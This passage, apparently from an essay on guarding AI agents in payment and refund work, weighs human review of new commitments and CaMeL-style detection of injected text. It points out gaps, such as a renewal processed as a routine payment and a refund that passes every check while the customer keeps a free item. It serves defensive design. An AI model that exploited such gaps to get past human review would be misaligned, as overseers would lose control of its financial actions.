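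OpenAI proposes limiting the agent to approved invoices and sending every new commitment to a person. This is sound, but somebody has to foresee that a renewal is a new commitment and give the payment system a way to recognise one. Otherwise the system will process it as an ordinary payment to a familiar vendor.

These designs also wouldn't stop the customer from returning the towels and keeping the free mug, because no rule requires her to return the mug too. Her refund would pass every check in the refund tool, the plan would contain no outsider's text for CaMeL to detect, and a staff member reviewing the refund would see nothing wrong.
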